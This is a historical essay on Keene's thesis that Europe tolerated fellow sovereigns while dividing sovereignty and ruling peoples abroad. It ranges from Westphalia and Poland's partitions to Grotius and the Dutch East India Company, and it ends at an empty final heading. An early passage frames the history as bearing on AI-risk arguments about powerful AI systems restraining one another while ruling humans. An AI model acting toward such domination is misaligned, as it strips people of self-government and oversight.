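# Toleration within Europe, civilizing rule beyond it: the dual-order thesis and its bearing on AI

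## The claim that modern international order had two halves

The dual-order thesis, put forward by the international relations scholar Edward Keene in *Beyond the Anarchical Society* (2002), holds that international order since the seventeenth century has had two halves. Within Europe, Keene argues, rulers came to recognize one another as equals and tolerate one another's differences. Outside Europe, the same governments took over land and powers of government from other peoples and justified this as promoting civilization.

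Keene's distinctive claim is that European conduct abroad formed an order, with its own law, institutions and stated purpose. In this field, an order is a settled pattern of conduct, with rules that the participants know and institutions through which they apply them. If he is right, historians can't treat the colonies as a place where the European rules simply lapsed.

The argument uses three terms. Sovereignty is the highest authority to govern a territory and its people, subject to no outside ruler. It consists of particular powers, such as making law, judging disputes, taxing and declaring war, and whether one ruler must hold all of them matters a good deal to the argument. Toleration here means leaving another ruler's religion, laws and government alone because one recognizes him as sovereign. A ruler can tolerate his neighbor in this sense while persecuting his own subjects. Civilization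 was the standard of government, commerce and property that Europeans used to rank peoples and to justify ruling some of them. Keene uses the word, along with "backward" and "barbaric", as nineteenth-century lawyers did, and says he does not endorse the ranking.

Some writers on AI risk have the same colonial history in mind when they ask whether powerful AI systems could restrain one another and still rule humans. The usefulness of the comparison depends on what happened in that history.

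### Bull's society of states

In his *Preface*, Keene describes his book's title as partly a tribute to Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977) and partly a criticism of it. According to *Bull's Political Vision* (2017), Bull's idea of international society became the central idea of the English School of international relations. The school developed around a British committee of theorists that first met in the late 1950s.

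Bull was responding to the view that states, with no world government above them, can only pursue their own interests. He granted that this describes part of what states do. He also saw some truth in a rival view, associated with Kant, that stresses loyalties and conflicts across borders. But he thought both views missed the social relations between states.

In this vocabulary, a states-system is a set of independent states whose actions regularly affect one another. An international society is a group of states that also accept common rules and institutions in their dealings. Two states that only spied on and fought each other would form a system, but hardly a society.

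*The orthodox theory of order in world politics*, the first chapter of Keene's book, describes how such a society is supposed to work. Each state recognizes the others as sovereign within their own borders, so no state may interfere in another's internal affairs, and each can keep its own way of life. Sovereignty also means that nobody stands above the members to make law, enforce it or keep the peace, so they have to rely on looser devices. The main one is the balance of power, a distribution of strength in which no single state can dominate the rest. Sometimes the great powers also take on a managing role. On this view, international law binds states only where they have agreed to it.

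The rule against interference protects a ruler whom the other members have recognized, and it doesn't obviously apply to anyone else. So the theory is incomplete without an account of how the rest of the world came to be included.

Richard Little's *Reassessing the Expansion of the International Society* (E-International Relations) reconstructs the usual account of how international society expanded. In that account, European states spent several centuries exchanging diplomatic missions, building up a body of law that set the terms of war among other things, and learning to think consciously about the balance of power. No other region had all three. The resulting society of states then spread until it covered the globe.

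Bull called this version the standard European view, but he found absurdities in it, such as the implication that China, Egypt and Persia became sovereign only when they joined a European club. Little finds a more complicated history in *The Expansion of International Society*, the volume Bull edited with Adam Watson in 1984. From the sixteenth century Europeans gained increasing control of the seas but, Mexico and Peru aside, could not push into the great landmasses. They traded at the edges, where local communities accepted them as equals, and European states tried to deal with Asian ones as moral and legal equals. Europeans began only in the nineteenth century to shut out states whose sovereignty they had earlier accepted. They did so through a standard of civilization, meaning the conditions a non-European state had to meet before they would recognize it as a full sovereign equal. Postcolonial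 governments gave a compatible account, describing their entry into international society as a return after others had wrongly denied their independence.

*Globalizing the international* (Burles, 2023) discusses the field's later shift from speaking of the "expansion" of international society to its "globalization".

### What Keene thinks this leaves out

In the *Conclusion* to his book, Keene says he aims to supplement the orthodox theory, and he does not dispute Bull's account of Europe. He credits the orthodox theorists with some excellent descriptions of how the states-system works, but complains that they almost completely ignored how Europeans behaved beyond Europe. When they did notice, they tended to treat the evidence as anomalous. Bull's own anomalies include the East India Company and the British Commonwealth, which covered a large part of the world.

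The argument goes back to Keene's doctoral thesis, *The colonising ethic and modern international society* (1998), which disputed three of Bull's claims. Bull read Hugo Grotius, an early seventeenth-century Dutch lawyer, as a theorist of absolute sovereignty. He dated modern international society to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and he explained its growth by the standard of civilization that Europeans imposed on non-European states.

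*Two patterns of order in modern world politics*, the fourth chapter of the 2002 book, presents the alternative to the picture of a society of states. While a system of equal and independent sovereign states was developing in Europe, Europeans were setting up colonial and imperial systems elsewhere. These systems depended above all on two practices that do not fit that picture.

One was divided sovereignty, in which two or more authorities hold the powers of government over one people. In the orthodox view, sovereignty is indivisible and each territory has only one sovereign. But if sovereignty is a collection of separate powers, an outside government can acquire some of them and leave the rest. A local ruler might go on judging his subjects and collecting taxes while a foreign power conducts his wars and diplomacy, and he would still be a sovereign of some kind. According to Keene, Europeans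 very seldom denied non-European rulers sovereignty altogether. They let these rulers keep the powers they judged them competent to exercise, and nearly always reserved certain others for a European government (or, in North America, for the United States federal government). Respectable lawyers defended this principle. Henry Sumner Maine, a prominent British international lawyer of the late nineteenth century, maintained that sovereignty had always been divisible and that the doctrine of indivisible sovereignty did not belong to international law.

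The other practice was enforcing the rights of individuals, above all to property. This included appropriation, or acquiring ownership of land or goods that the taker treats as unowned. In the colonial systems, settlers, traders and companies had claims of their own, whereas the orthodox picture treats states as the only subjects of international law. The two practices fit together because somebody with a claim to land or goods wants a court that will uphold it, and a European government that takes over a local ruler's judicial powers can supply one.

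Keene illustrates the contrast with two imagined officials. A nineteenth-century British diplomat would have found it inconceivable to claim a right to exercise any of France's sovereign powers. His counterpart in the colonial service would have thought it entirely proper to take over some of an Indian prince's powers, even those guaranteed to the prince by an earlier treaty, if that would bring progress or end corruption.

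The treaty makes the example useful because it shows that the contrast doesn't come from a lack of British promises to the prince. Both officials also serve the same government in the same century, so neither national character nor period can explain the contrast. The official reads the promise differently because of whom Britain made it to. A skeptic could reply that France had a large army and the prince did not. The example can't settle that, since it is imagined and only illustrates attitudes. Only the record of what officials wrote and did can show whether they thought in terms of different rules or merely of weaker opponents.

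Property distinguishes the two orders less clearly than divided sovereignty does. Keene cites a lawyer, Alexander Fachiri, who wrote in 1925 that members of the society of states did not need to declare private property inviolable, because they all already accepted that it was. Respect for property was therefore common to both orders, which seem to have differed in who enforced it. Within Europe, each state protected property under its own laws, while beyond Europe a foreign government might take over part of the local one to do so. On this reading, the rule about property depends heavily on the rule about divided sovereignty.

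### Civilization as a border and as a purpose

In Keene's account, Europeans used the idea of civilization to decide which of the two sets of rules applied to whom, and to state the purpose of the order outside Europe.

The idea served as a border between what lawyers called the family of civilized nations and everybody else. This distinction was commonplace in legal texts by the middle of the nineteenth century. Keene's model example, the Scottish jurist James Lorimer's *Institutes of the Law of Nations*, came out a little later, in 1883. Governments within the family owed each other respect for their equality and independence, so that peoples with different cultures and politics could live together in peace. Lawyers thought different legal rules and forms of government were appropriate outside it.

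As a purpose, civilization meant changing other societies by promoting commerce, technology, good government and individual rights, especially to property. Anyone who takes that program seriously has a reason to reject toleration as a rule outside Europe. If the aim is to alter how a people governs itself and holds its land, leaving its laws alone is a failure. The thesis thus explains the difference in rules by a difference in aims. On this reading, a colonial official who overrides a treaty can think he is carrying out his government's purpose there rather than breaking the rules.

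In principle, Europeans could have used the idea of civilization in only one of these two ways. They could have drawn a border around civilized nations and had nothing to do with anybody outside it, or tried to spread their institutions everywhere, including to backward corners of Europe, without drawing any border. Using the idea both ways was convenient for them, because the people who decided whether a state was civilized also held the powers they would have to give back if they decided it was. Little reports the lawyer Ian Brownlie's finding that by the mid-nineteenth century statehood depended on collective recognition, which did not depend on any objective legal criteria. Bull observed that the European states could not meet every part of the standard themselves.

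This is Keene's clearest disagreement with the English School. Its members knew about the standard of civilization, but they treated it as an entrance requirement that mattered when a state like Japan applied to join. Keene replies that the idea had shaped relations between Europeans and non-Europeans for at least fifty years before anybody's entry was in question. By then Europeans had built whole systems of government around it. He concedes that some English School writers partly recognized this. He finds hints of it in Martin Wight, who had an early interest in British colonialism, and says that Watson went furthest, by placing empires and states-systems at opposite ends of a spectrum. But even Watson, in his work on the modern period, stayed fairly close to the orthodox idea of a society of states.

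### When the division hardened

Keene dates the colonial practices to the seventeenth century, alongside European sovereign equality, but he dates the principle for sorting people later. Grotius, whose *De Jure Belli ac Pacis* appeared in 1625, gave Europeans arguments that they used to justify what they did abroad. But he thought the law of nations, the older name for the law between rulers and between peoples, was broadly the same for everyone, so he did not divide the world in two. He meant his argument that sovereignty was divisible to apply to European rulers as much as to any others. Keene allows a few exceptions. The one that mattered later was Grotius's remark that the indigenous peoples of America lived in a condition of natural simplicity, because others could use it to build theories of colonial appropriation.

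In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Europeans began to treat equality as the norm among themselves and imperial supremacy as the norm in their relations with everyone else. This vision of a divided world was fully developed by about 1850.

The more careful English School history puts the turn at nearly the same time, which gives the date some support, since Bull and Watson had no stake in Keene's thesis. They and their contributors give more weight to material causes. Freight rates fell, steamships could go up the rivers of Africa and China, railways reached places without rivers, firearms improved, and European medicine made it possible to survive in the tropics. Little points out that these changes could instead have led to more trade and diplomacy between equals. He thinks the deciding factor was a change in how Europeans and Americans saw themselves, in which racial theories played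 a large part. His view is close to Keene's own emphasis on ideas.

An early case can show the practices without showing the principle. If a seventeenth-century trading company signed a treaty that split the powers of government between it and an Asian ruler, that would show divided sovereignty outside Europe. It would show a dual order only if Europeans would have refused similar terms among themselves, and in Grotius's day they might well have accepted them. The strongest evidence for the thesis should therefore come from the nineteenth century, and anyone who projects the full division back to 1648 is claiming more than Keene does.

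The sharp division did not last long either. During the twentieth century, governments tried to merge the two orders. Keene insists that the merging went in both directions, with non-European peoples winning recognition as sovereign and Europeans beginning to accuse one another of barbarism, above all in the two world wars. He thinks the resulting order still has both purposes, toleration and civilization, and admits he has no clear answer to how they could be reconciled.

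### What the cases have to show

The thesis bundles together things that could be true or false separately. Three of them can be checked against particular cases:

1. Both orders existed. European states had a working practice of mutual recognition among themselves, and a regular pattern of rule over others, at the same time.
2. The orders had different rules. Europeans thought themselves entitled to do things to non-European rulers and peoples that they did not think themselves entitled to do to each other.
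3. Restraint in one order did not restrain conduct in the other. A government that respected its European neighbors' independence was not, for that reason, any gentler with the peoples it ruled or dispossessed elsewhere.

Showing that the two orders existed would require evidence that officials and lawyers repeatedly relied on the same arrangements and expected others to do so. A string of conquests is not enough, and neither is a string of European peace treaties that everyone broke. Keene's doctoral thesis presented its picture of international society as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model that scholars compare with messy cases, so an occasional breach doesn't refute the claim. Enough breaches would, though, and European states were often in conflict with one another.

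The best evidence that Europeans applied different rules inside and outside Europe is a pair of similar acts that the same people judged differently, like the example of the two officials but drawn from the archives. If European governments broke treaties with each other about as readily as they broke treaties with Indian princes, the contrast would reflect differences in opportunity and strength rather than different rules.

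The claim about restraint is stronger than the claim that the two orders coexisted, because coexisting orders can still influence each other. A legislature used to hearing arguments about sovereign equality might apply them to a colony. A rival power might object to an annexation for its own reasons and so protect the people concerned. Non-European governments might also use the European rules for their own ends, and Little describes something of the kind. In the nineteenth century the Ottoman, Japanese and Chinese empires imitated European practice, and translations of European and American textbooks on international law helped such states assert their rights against the Europeans. Each of these would count against the claim, at least in part. The strongest evidence for it would be an occasion when restraint could have carried over because somebody appealed to the European rule, but the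 Europeans refused.

A still stronger claim would be that the peace inside Europe helped produce the domination outside it. Governments that did not fear their neighbors could have spared more soldiers and money for conquest. The rule against interference could also have shielded colonial rulers from outside objections, if every European government treated another's colonies as that government's internal business. But the failures of European peace could as easily have been the cause, with rivals grabbing territory because they did not trust one another. Keene says that the two patterns developed over roughly the same period, and his central claim doesn't need one to have caused the other. To establish a causal link, a historian would have to find a government that did something abroad because of what it had settled with its neighbors in Europe, and give some reason to think it would have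 acted differently without the settlement.

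## Religious peace and sovereign equality within Europe

The best-known evidence for toleration among European rulers comes from Germany, where Catholic and Lutheran princes had to coexist within the Holy Roman Empire. The empire was a union of several hundred territories and cities in central Europe under an elected emperor. Its members, called estates, met in an assembly called the imperial diet. After more than thirty years of religious conflict, some of it open war, the diet agreed on terms in 1555.

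### Augsburg and the ruler's choice

The Peace of Augsburg covered Catholics and followers of the Augsburg Confession, the Lutheran statement of faith. The emperor and the Catholic estates promised to leave the Lutheran estates in peace, and the Lutheran estates promised the same. In the German History in Documents and Images translation, *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, the Lutherans' promise covers the Catholics' "lands, people, dominions, government" as well as their worship. That is close to toleration in Keene's sense. Another clause forbade an estate to win over a neighbor's subjects or to protect them against their own ruler.

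In return for this restraint, rulers gained the right of reformation, the power to decide which of the two religions their territory would follow. According to *German History in Documents and Images*, with certain exceptions, only the princes and other members of the diet had this right, and they could require their subjects to conform or emigrate. Lawyers later summarized this rule as *cuius regio, eius religio*, meaning that whoever rules the land decides its religion.

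A subject who rejected his ruler's religion could do little more than sell his goods and leave with his family. Under the clause reproduced in German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*, he first had to pay for his release from servile obligations and settle any taxes he owed. There was an exception for cities where Catholics and Lutherans already worshipped side by side, and the article included in RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555* let both continue.

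The Peace covered only Catholics and Lutherans, not Calvinists, Anabaptists or anyone else. The two sides also failed to agree about Catholic Church lands. Ferdinand, who presided over the diet for his brother, the emperor Charles V, inserted a rule that a bishop who turned Lutheran must give up his office and its income. Lutherans never accepted this, and in the 1580s an archbishop of Cologne who had converted fought and lost a war to keep his territory.

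None of the parties thought religious division was good. The Empire remained officially Catholic, and they all described the Peace as a stopgap until Christians reunited. This fits Williams's (2002) broader argument in *Territorial borders, toleration and the English School*, which describes international society as partly an agreement to disagree about how a society should be run. He thinks that in the versions of international society Bull and the theorist Robert Jackson defended, states merely put up with their differences until they can overcome them. Williams also objects that such an arrangement gives each state too much freedom to be intolerant at home, a freedom that was a large part of the bargain at Augsburg.

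### What changed in 1648

The bargain broke down in the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), which began as a revolt in Bohemia and drew in Denmark, Sweden and France. The war ended with the Peace of Westphalia, which consisted mainly of two treaties. The emperor made one with France at Münster and the other with Sweden at Osnabrück. The Osnabrück treaty contains most of the religious settlement.

The Peace of Westphalia restored the Peace of Augsburg and admitted Calvinists, so the Empire now had three lawful confessions and permitted no others. Its more original provision set January 1, 1624 as a reference date. Whichever side had held a church property on that day could keep it or get it back. The Protestants had wanted 1618, before their defeats, and the Catholics around 1630, after their victories, so 1624 was roughly a compromise.

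The negotiators extended the same test to worship. Subjects who had practiced their religion in a territory in 1624 could continue to do so, whatever their ruler believed. Those who had not could worship privately at home, and their ruler was not supposed to exclude them from trades or inheritance because of their faith. In January 1646 the Protestant estates had argued at Osnabrück that the right to emigrate alone was no concession, since almost all Germans were free people, not serfs tied to the land.

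German History in Documents and Images describes the result as the end of the ruler's right to make subjects choose between conformity and emigration. This captures the main change but slightly overstates it, because a later clause still provides for dissenters without rights from 1624 whom a ruler orders to leave, giving them several years to go. The emperor also kept most of his hereditary lands out of the arrangement, so the most powerful Catholic ruler in the Empire accepted far less than he required of others.

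Saxony shows the effect of the reference year. Its elector, Augustus, became a Catholic in 1697 so that he could be elected king of Poland. Under the terms of 1555 he might have tried to make Saxony Catholic too. With the reference year in force, his subjects remained Lutheran, and Saxony even continued to preside over the Protestant group in the diet.

The treaty gave that group a formal role. Catholics had a majority in the diet, so they could have decided any religious dispute in their own favor by an ordinary vote. Wyduckl explains in *The Imperial Constitution and Imperial Doctrine of Public Law* that the two sides instead voted separately on religious matters and then had to reach an agreement. In Wyduckl's view, rulers kept their right of reformation, but the reference year removed most of the danger from it.

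Straumann (2007), in *The Peace of Westphalia (1648) as a Secular Constitution*, argues that the treaties took sovereignty over religious affairs out of the princes' hands and gave courts a secular procedure that excluded religious reasoning when deciding religious disputes. In his view, this is why the settlement worked so well.

If Straumann is right, toleration and sovereignty were not linked in the way the orthodox theory holds. Under the Peace of Augsburg, rulers left one another alone because each had authority over his own land, and within about sixty years they were at war. The Peace of Westphalia lasted longer, and it gave each ruler less authority. It also gave Protestants outside a territory a legal ground for objecting to how its ruler treated Protestants inside it, which is almost the opposite of a rule against interference. The comparison can't prove that the limits on rulers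 caused the longer peace, since exhaustion after thirty years of war must have helped. But it counts against the idea that Westphalia brought peace by making each prince supreme at home.

### The princes' bundle of powers

The princes had broad powers but were not supreme. An important prince could tax, judge and keep an army. Westphalia also confirmed his right to make alliances with foreign states, provided he did not use it against the emperor, the Empire, its public peace or the treaty itself. The emperor kept some powers of his own and shared others, such as the power to declare war for the Empire, with the diet. Two imperial courts could hear complaints against a prince from other princes and often from his own subjects.

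Under these limits, an imperial court could even suspend a prince from government, which nobody could legally do to the king of France. In the early eighteenth century Duke Karl Leopold of Mecklenburg-Schwerin fell out with his nobles over taxes and tried to rule without their consent. The nobles went to one such court, the Aulic Council in Vienna. In 1719 troops from Hanover and Brunswick entered the duchy on the emperor's behalf, and in 1728 the council suspended the duke and put his brother in charge.

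One ruler could even have a different standing in different territories. The elector of Brandenburg held Brandenburg as a member of the Empire but was fully sovereign in the duchy of Prussia, which lay outside it. In 1701 he took a royal title based on Prussia.

This was divided sovereignty, which Keene regards as typical of European rule abroad, and it lasted in central Europe until the Empire ended in 1806. That makes it harder to defend dating the two sets of rules to 1648, but it fits Keene's later date for the sharp division rather well.

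The Holy Roman Empire also shows that dividing sovereignty need not subject one ruler to another. The German princes sat in the diet that made the Empire's laws, and the electors among them chose the emperor. They answered to him in the Empire's shared institutions but could also use those institutions against him. An arrangement that divided the powers of government but gave the weaker party no vote and no court would be very different, even if lawyers described both in the same terms.

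### How Westphalia became a founding moment

The idea that Westphalia founded a system of independent states came much later. Keene traces it to two historians who wrote against revolutionary France and Napoleon. Christophe-Guillaume Koch, who taught diplomatic history and public law at Strasbourg, published a history of European peace treaties in 1796–97 that began with Westphalia. Arnold Heeren, a professor at Göttingen, published his handbook on the European states-system and its colonies in 1809, when Napoleon controlled most of Germany.

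Heeren thought the system's essential feature was its internal freedom, meaning the independence of its members, including weak ones. France was at that time annexing its neighbors, setting up dependent republics and handing crowns to Napoleon's relatives. If Europe had been a system of independent states resting on treaties for a century and a half, Napoleon was destroying a lawful order, but he could more easily present himself as the latest of its very powerful rulers if it had always been a patchwork of overlapping rights. On Keene's account, Koch and Heeren supplied the history of a system of independent states, and it suited the governments that defeated Napoleon and wanted a principle on which to restore the old order.

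Later scholars adopted this account without its political purpose. Bull used Heeren's work when he defined a states-system. Keene objects that an argument from one political struggle thus became the standard description of how modern international politics had always worked.

A political motive doesn't make a historical claim false, so Keene's argument needs support from the treaties themselves. Andreas Osiander's *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2003) provides it. He argues that international relations scholars judge the present against a largely imaginary past. The treaties do not establish a principle of sovereign equality or a rule against intervention. The German princes had their territorial powers and made alliances well before 1648. Osiander also rejects the usual story of the war, in which a Habsburg emperor threatened to dominate Europe and other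 states fought to stay independent. He thinks that story draws heavily on the propaganda of the emperor's enemies, and that France and Sweden entered the war mostly to expand their own power.

An article on Oxford University Press's blog (2014) supports the negative part of this claim. The treaties were not a general European settlement that most powers joined, and they do not mention the balance of power. The article suggests that much of the confusion arises because the treaties were both agreements between the Empire and two foreign crowns and part of the Empire's own constitution. Readers who mistake the constitutional clauses for rules between independent states will wrongly see the treaties as a charter of sovereignty. The parties' promise to uphold the treaties is strong evidence against that reading, because it allowed France and Sweden to claim a right to intervene in Germany to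 defend its constitution.

The term "Westphalian system" has meant a fixed set of ideas about state sovereignty, territory and non-intervention only since the late 1960s. Schmidt (2011), in *To Order the Minds of Scholars*, finds that earlier writers on international relations attached various meanings to the Peace of Westphalia, and that some saw in it the beginnings of collective security.

So the treaties can't establish the first half of the dual-order thesis, and Keene doesn't rely on them to. But European rulers could still have developed a practice of mutual recognition gradually, through ordinary diplomacy, without writing it into a founding treaty, and Osiander's criticism doesn't rule this out. Governments that believed the mistaken history could also have helped to create a real rule by acting on it after 1815. Finding out whether the practice existed before then requires looking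 at how states treated neighbors they could have destroyed.

### Poland, the wars and Ireland

The partitions of Poland are the strongest evidence against the thesis. Poland, joined with Lithuania in a commonwealth, was one of the largest states in Europe. It had an elected king, and other European governments signed treaties with it and received its envoys, so it clearly belonged to the society of European states. Between 1772 and 1795, three of its neighbors divided it up and abolished it.

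In the 1760s Catherine II of Russia, with Prussian support, demanded political rights for Poland's Orthodox and Protestant minorities. In 1767 her ambassador had several opponents, including two Catholic bishops, arrested and deported to Russia. The next year Poland had to sign a treaty that made Russia the guarantor of its constitution. Russia used religious toleration as a reason to interfere in Poland, as the Westphalian guarantee had allowed foreign powers to do in Germany.

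The partition of 1772 followed four years of revolt and war. Russia, Prussia and Austria took nearly a third of Poland's territory. They cited disorder in the country, and Prussia and Austria also revived old dynastic claims. The three powers also wanted to avoid a quarrel with one another. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, Austria feared its gains, and Frederick II of Prussia saw that all three could avoid conflict by expanding at Poland's expense. Poland became a third party, a state whose fate other states settle by agreement among themselves. They divided it partly to preserve the balance of power, which in the orthodox theory helps protect the independence of states.

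In 1791 the Polish diet adopted a constitution meant to give the country a working government. Prussia had signed a defensive alliance with Poland the year before, but it refused to help when Russia invaded in 1792, and in 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition. This time the excuse was the spread of French revolutionary ideas. After a Polish uprising in 1794, Russia, Prussia and Austria took what was left, and in 1797 they secretly agreed to suppress the name of the kingdom for good.

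Frederick also compared his new Polish subjects to the Iroquois and presented his rule as bringing order and industry to a backward people. The language of civilization could therefore be used against a recognized European state well before lawyers had finished distinguishing Europe from the rest of the world in law.

The wars, though numerous, are weaker evidence. Between 1648 and 1815 the major powers fought over the Spanish and Austrian successions and much else, and then for more than twenty years over revolutionary and Napoleonic France. But a society of states in Bull's sense can contain wars, so the relevant evidence is what the winners did. Until the 1790s they usually took a province, a fortress or a colony and left the loser's government in place. When Frederick seized Silesia from Austria in the 1740s, he broke his father's promise to respect the Austrian succession. Yet the peace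 terms of 1742 required him to leave the Catholic religion in Silesia as he found it, so some restraint about religion survived even open conquest.

Ireland differs because other governments treated it as a possession of the English crown. English officials spoke about it in terms that later became familiar overseas. Sir John Davies, the crown's attorney general for Ireland, argued in 1612 that war had to break a barbarous country before it could be capable of good government. Catholics held about three-fifths of Irish land in 1641 and about a seventh by 1703, after two conquests and the confiscations that followed. In 1691 the last Catholic army surrendered at Limerick in return for a promise of religious toleration. The Protestant parliament in Dublin began passing laws against Catholics before it ratified the terms six years later, with important parts removed.

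Toleration in Keene's sense was never meant to cover Irish Catholics, since they had no recognized ruler of their own. The definition therefore holds, but the thesis's claim about toleration within Europe becomes narrower. The European rule protected recognized rulers in Europe and, indirectly, subjects who wanted what their ruler wanted, rather than everyone who was European or Christian.

### A rule that states broke, or no rule

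Breaking a norm doesn't show that the norm didn't exist, just as a murder doesn't show that a country has no law against murder. The Polish case could therefore be a breach of a norm of toleration. But any act of intolerance could be explained this way, so the claim that there was a norm needs evidence that would look different if there had been none.

If the norm existed, states that broke it should have offered excuses that took the rule for granted, and bystanders should have objected to the act as wrong as well as dangerous. Some violations might have been punished or repaired. The norm should also have prevented some conquests, so weak states should have survived more often than one would expect from their power alone.

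In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered about 20,000 Protestants to leave his territory, many of them at a few days' notice. The Protestant estates protested at the diet that the Peace of Westphalia gave such people years to leave. The archbishop said that these Protestants were rebels and therefore not protected, rather than claiming that he could do as he liked. He made some concessions over timing, but the expulsion went ahead, and Prussia took in most of the refugees. The expulsion breached a norm that both sides still acknowledged, since the protest and the excuse both appealed to the same treaty.

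The Polish record is more mixed. In 1772 the three powers offered legal claims and made the Polish diet ratify its own losses, which they would hardly have done if conquest had needed no justification. In Britain the *Annual Register*, a yearbook that Edmund Burke had edited, called the partition the first great breach in the modern political system of Europe. But no government went to war over it or imposed any penalty. Two more partitions followed, with weaker justifications. By 1795 a rule against abolishing states does not seem to have been restraining the three powers in their dealings with Poland.

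Bull's answer, which Williams quotes, is that the society of states has in practice ranked the independence of any particular state below the preservation of the society as a whole. On this view, the partition of Poland followed the rules rather than breaking them, which is probably how the great powers saw it. But it also means that a weak state had its independence only as long as stronger states could not settle their differences more easily by dividing it.

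The survival of small states is better evidence for restraint. Most of the Empire's small territories, including cities of a few thousand people, lasted from 1648 to the 1790s beside neighbors who could easily have overrun them. Their own strength can't explain this, and rivalry among the larger states can explain only part of it. The imperial courts and a general respect for established titles must have helped protect them. When French armies defeated the Empire and its institutions stopped working, larger German states quickly took the small ones. In 1803 all but six of about fifty free cities lost their independence, as did nearly all the church territories.

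European rulers' restraint over religion was therefore older and firmer than their restraint over one another's independence. Within the Holy Roman Empire, rulers accepted a limited religious truce in 1555 and a stronger one in 1648, which also protected many subjects and was backed by courts and separate voting by Catholics and Protestants. Across Europe, the equality of sovereigns became an established doctrine only in the eighteenth century. The Swiss diplomat Emer de Vattel gave its best-known statement in 1758, writing that a small republic is as much a sovereign state as the most powerful kingdom. The doctrine did not prevent the first partition of Poland in 1772.

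At the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15, the governments that had beaten Napoleon had a chance to apply that doctrine. They restored a number of kings and left defeated France nearly intact, but they did not restore the independence of Poland, the republics of Venice and Genoa, or most of the German free cities. Austria kept Venice, and the king of Sardinia got Genoa.

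## Dutch treaties with Asian rulers and Grotius's theory of divided sovereignty

On February 25, 1603, the Dutch captain Jacob van Heemskerck captured a Portuguese merchant ship, the *Santa Catarina*, in the Strait of Singapore. The ship and its cargo fetched more than three million guilders, then about £300,000, at auction in Amsterdam the next year. The Dutch were fighting for independence from Philip III, who ruled both Spain and Portugal, but van Heemskerck had no commission to attack Portuguese shipping. His employers, a group of Amsterdam merchants, had told him to use force only in self-defense or to recover damages.

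By then those merchants had joined others to form the Dutch East India Company, which had a monopoly on Dutch trade with Asia. In September 1604 an Amsterdam court awarded the prize to the Company's directors and to van Heemskerck and his crew. The directors still wanted a short, angry pamphlet to win over the Dutch public and foreign kings, so they turned to Hugo Grotius, then a little-known lawyer of twenty-one. According to the introduction to the 2006 edition of Grotius's *Commentary on the Law of Prize and Booty*, he ignored a request to publish quickly and wrote a long treatise on the law of war. Apart from one chapter, it stayed in manuscript until the nineteenth century.

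Grotius argued that van Heemskerck had acted for a sovereign Dutch state in a public war. Few lawyers of the time would have agreed, and even Henry IV of France, an ally of the Dutch, said that they might be free but were certainly not sovereign. Grotius also argued that the Company could have fought on its own account, because individuals have a natural right to defend themselves and punish wrongdoers wherever no court can help them. No court could hold the Portuguese to account on the high seas, so a company of merchants could punish them there for violently obstructing its trade.

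The chapter that Grotius did publish, *The Free Sea* (1609), rejected Portugal's claim to own the East Indies by discovery. The peoples there had always had their own kings and laws, he wrote, and could trade with anyone they liked. Yet after finishing the treatise, he drafted letters in which the Company's directors promised allied Asian rulers continued military and naval support and asked them to sell spices only to the Dutch. To defend both positions, he had to explain what a ruler could sign away and still be a ruler.

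### Separating the powers of government

Grotius gave his fullest account in *De Jure Belli ac Pacis* (1625). He defines a power as sovereign when no other human being has the legal authority to annul its acts. He says sovereignty is in itself a single thing, but people sometimes divide it. A people that chooses a king may keep some powers and give him the others outright, so that each is supreme in its own share. He expects the objection that two supreme authorities will get in each other's way. He answers that every form of government has drawbacks, and that the legal question is what the founders intended.

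Blom and Somos (2020) argue in *Public-Private Concord through Divided Sovereignty* that Grotius let private corporations hold some of these powers too, under certain conditions. On their reading, he saw the Company as an association that worked alongside the state for shared ends, not as a hybrid of company and state, and he thought it could justly go to war only if the state permitted it and there was no working court.

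Grotius's argument becomes dangerous when those who share sovereignty come into conflict, because a war between them can lawfully end with one holding all of it. He says that anyone who has a share of sovereignty must also have the right to defend it by force. If a king invades the people's share, they may fight him, and by the law of war he can lose his own share as well.

Grotius used this reasoning to defend the Dutch Revolt. He argued that Philip II had taxed the Low Countries without the consent of their assemblies. The States of Holland, the assembly of the richest province, already held some of the powers of government, so it could punish Philip for breaking the constitution and take over the rest. Van Ittersum (2017), in *Global Constitutionalism in the Early Modern Period*, shows that Grotius justified the Company's wars against its own Asian allies in similar terms. He argued that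 the Company had become a co-ruler by treaty, so when it judged that its allies had broken the treaty, it could punish them and become sole ruler.

Grotius applied the same set of rules in the Netherlands and in Asia. They helped Dutch assemblies throw off a distant king, but they also helped a Dutch company take over from local rulers in Asia. Keene reads him the same way, so the early Dutch treaties are evidence that sovereignty was divided in practice, rather than evidence of a dual order.

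### Promises between unequal parties

The argument could work in Asia only if an island ruler's promise bound him even though the Company was far stronger. Grotius started from the rule that people must keep their agreements. He took this to be part of natural law, which holds between all peoples, and he said expressly that a difference of religion does not make a treaty invalid.

According to the headings of the *Translation of the 1646 Edition of the De Jure Belli ac Pacis*, a ruler can remain sovereign under an unequal alliance or while paying tribute. Grotius compares the weaker ally to a Roman client, who owed his powerful patron deference but was still a free man.

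Grotius thought that someone who promises out of fear has still consented, but that the other party ought to release him if it caused the fear unjustly. He made an exception for formal public wars, where the law of nations upheld even promises that one side had extracted through fear. A ruler who signed a treaty after losing such a war therefore had few grounds for contesting it.

Grotius also thought a people could promise to sell a product to only one buyer, if that buyer would resell it to others at a fair price. He found the arrangement especially reasonable where the buyer was paying to protect the seller. He had already defended the Company's exclusive contracts against the English East India Company at conferences in London in 1613 and The Hague in 1615, where the English negotiators quoted his own *The Free Sea* against him.

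No court had authority over both the Company and its allies, so each had to judge for itself whether the other had kept the treaty. Islanders could in principle have found the Company in breach, perhaps for failing to protect them, and gone to war over it, but only the Company had a fleet to enforce its judgment.

Grotius remarks in the same book that in such alliances a much stronger ally usually takes over real sovereignty bit by bit, especially if the treaty is perpetual and lets it put garrisons in the weaker party's towns. If the weaker party puts up with this for long enough, he adds, the usurpation can become a right. He was writing about ancient Greece and Rome, but by 1625 the Company had done much the same in the Spice Islands.

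None of these steps depends on the idea that Asians were uncivilized. Brett (2016), in *The space of politics and the space of war*, notes that Grotius's book of 1625 does not use the argument from civilization, although writers in France and the Netherlands had already used it to promote overseas settlement. The civilizing purpose that Keene finds in colonial rule was therefore not part of the original case for the Company's treaties.

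### The nutmeg treaties

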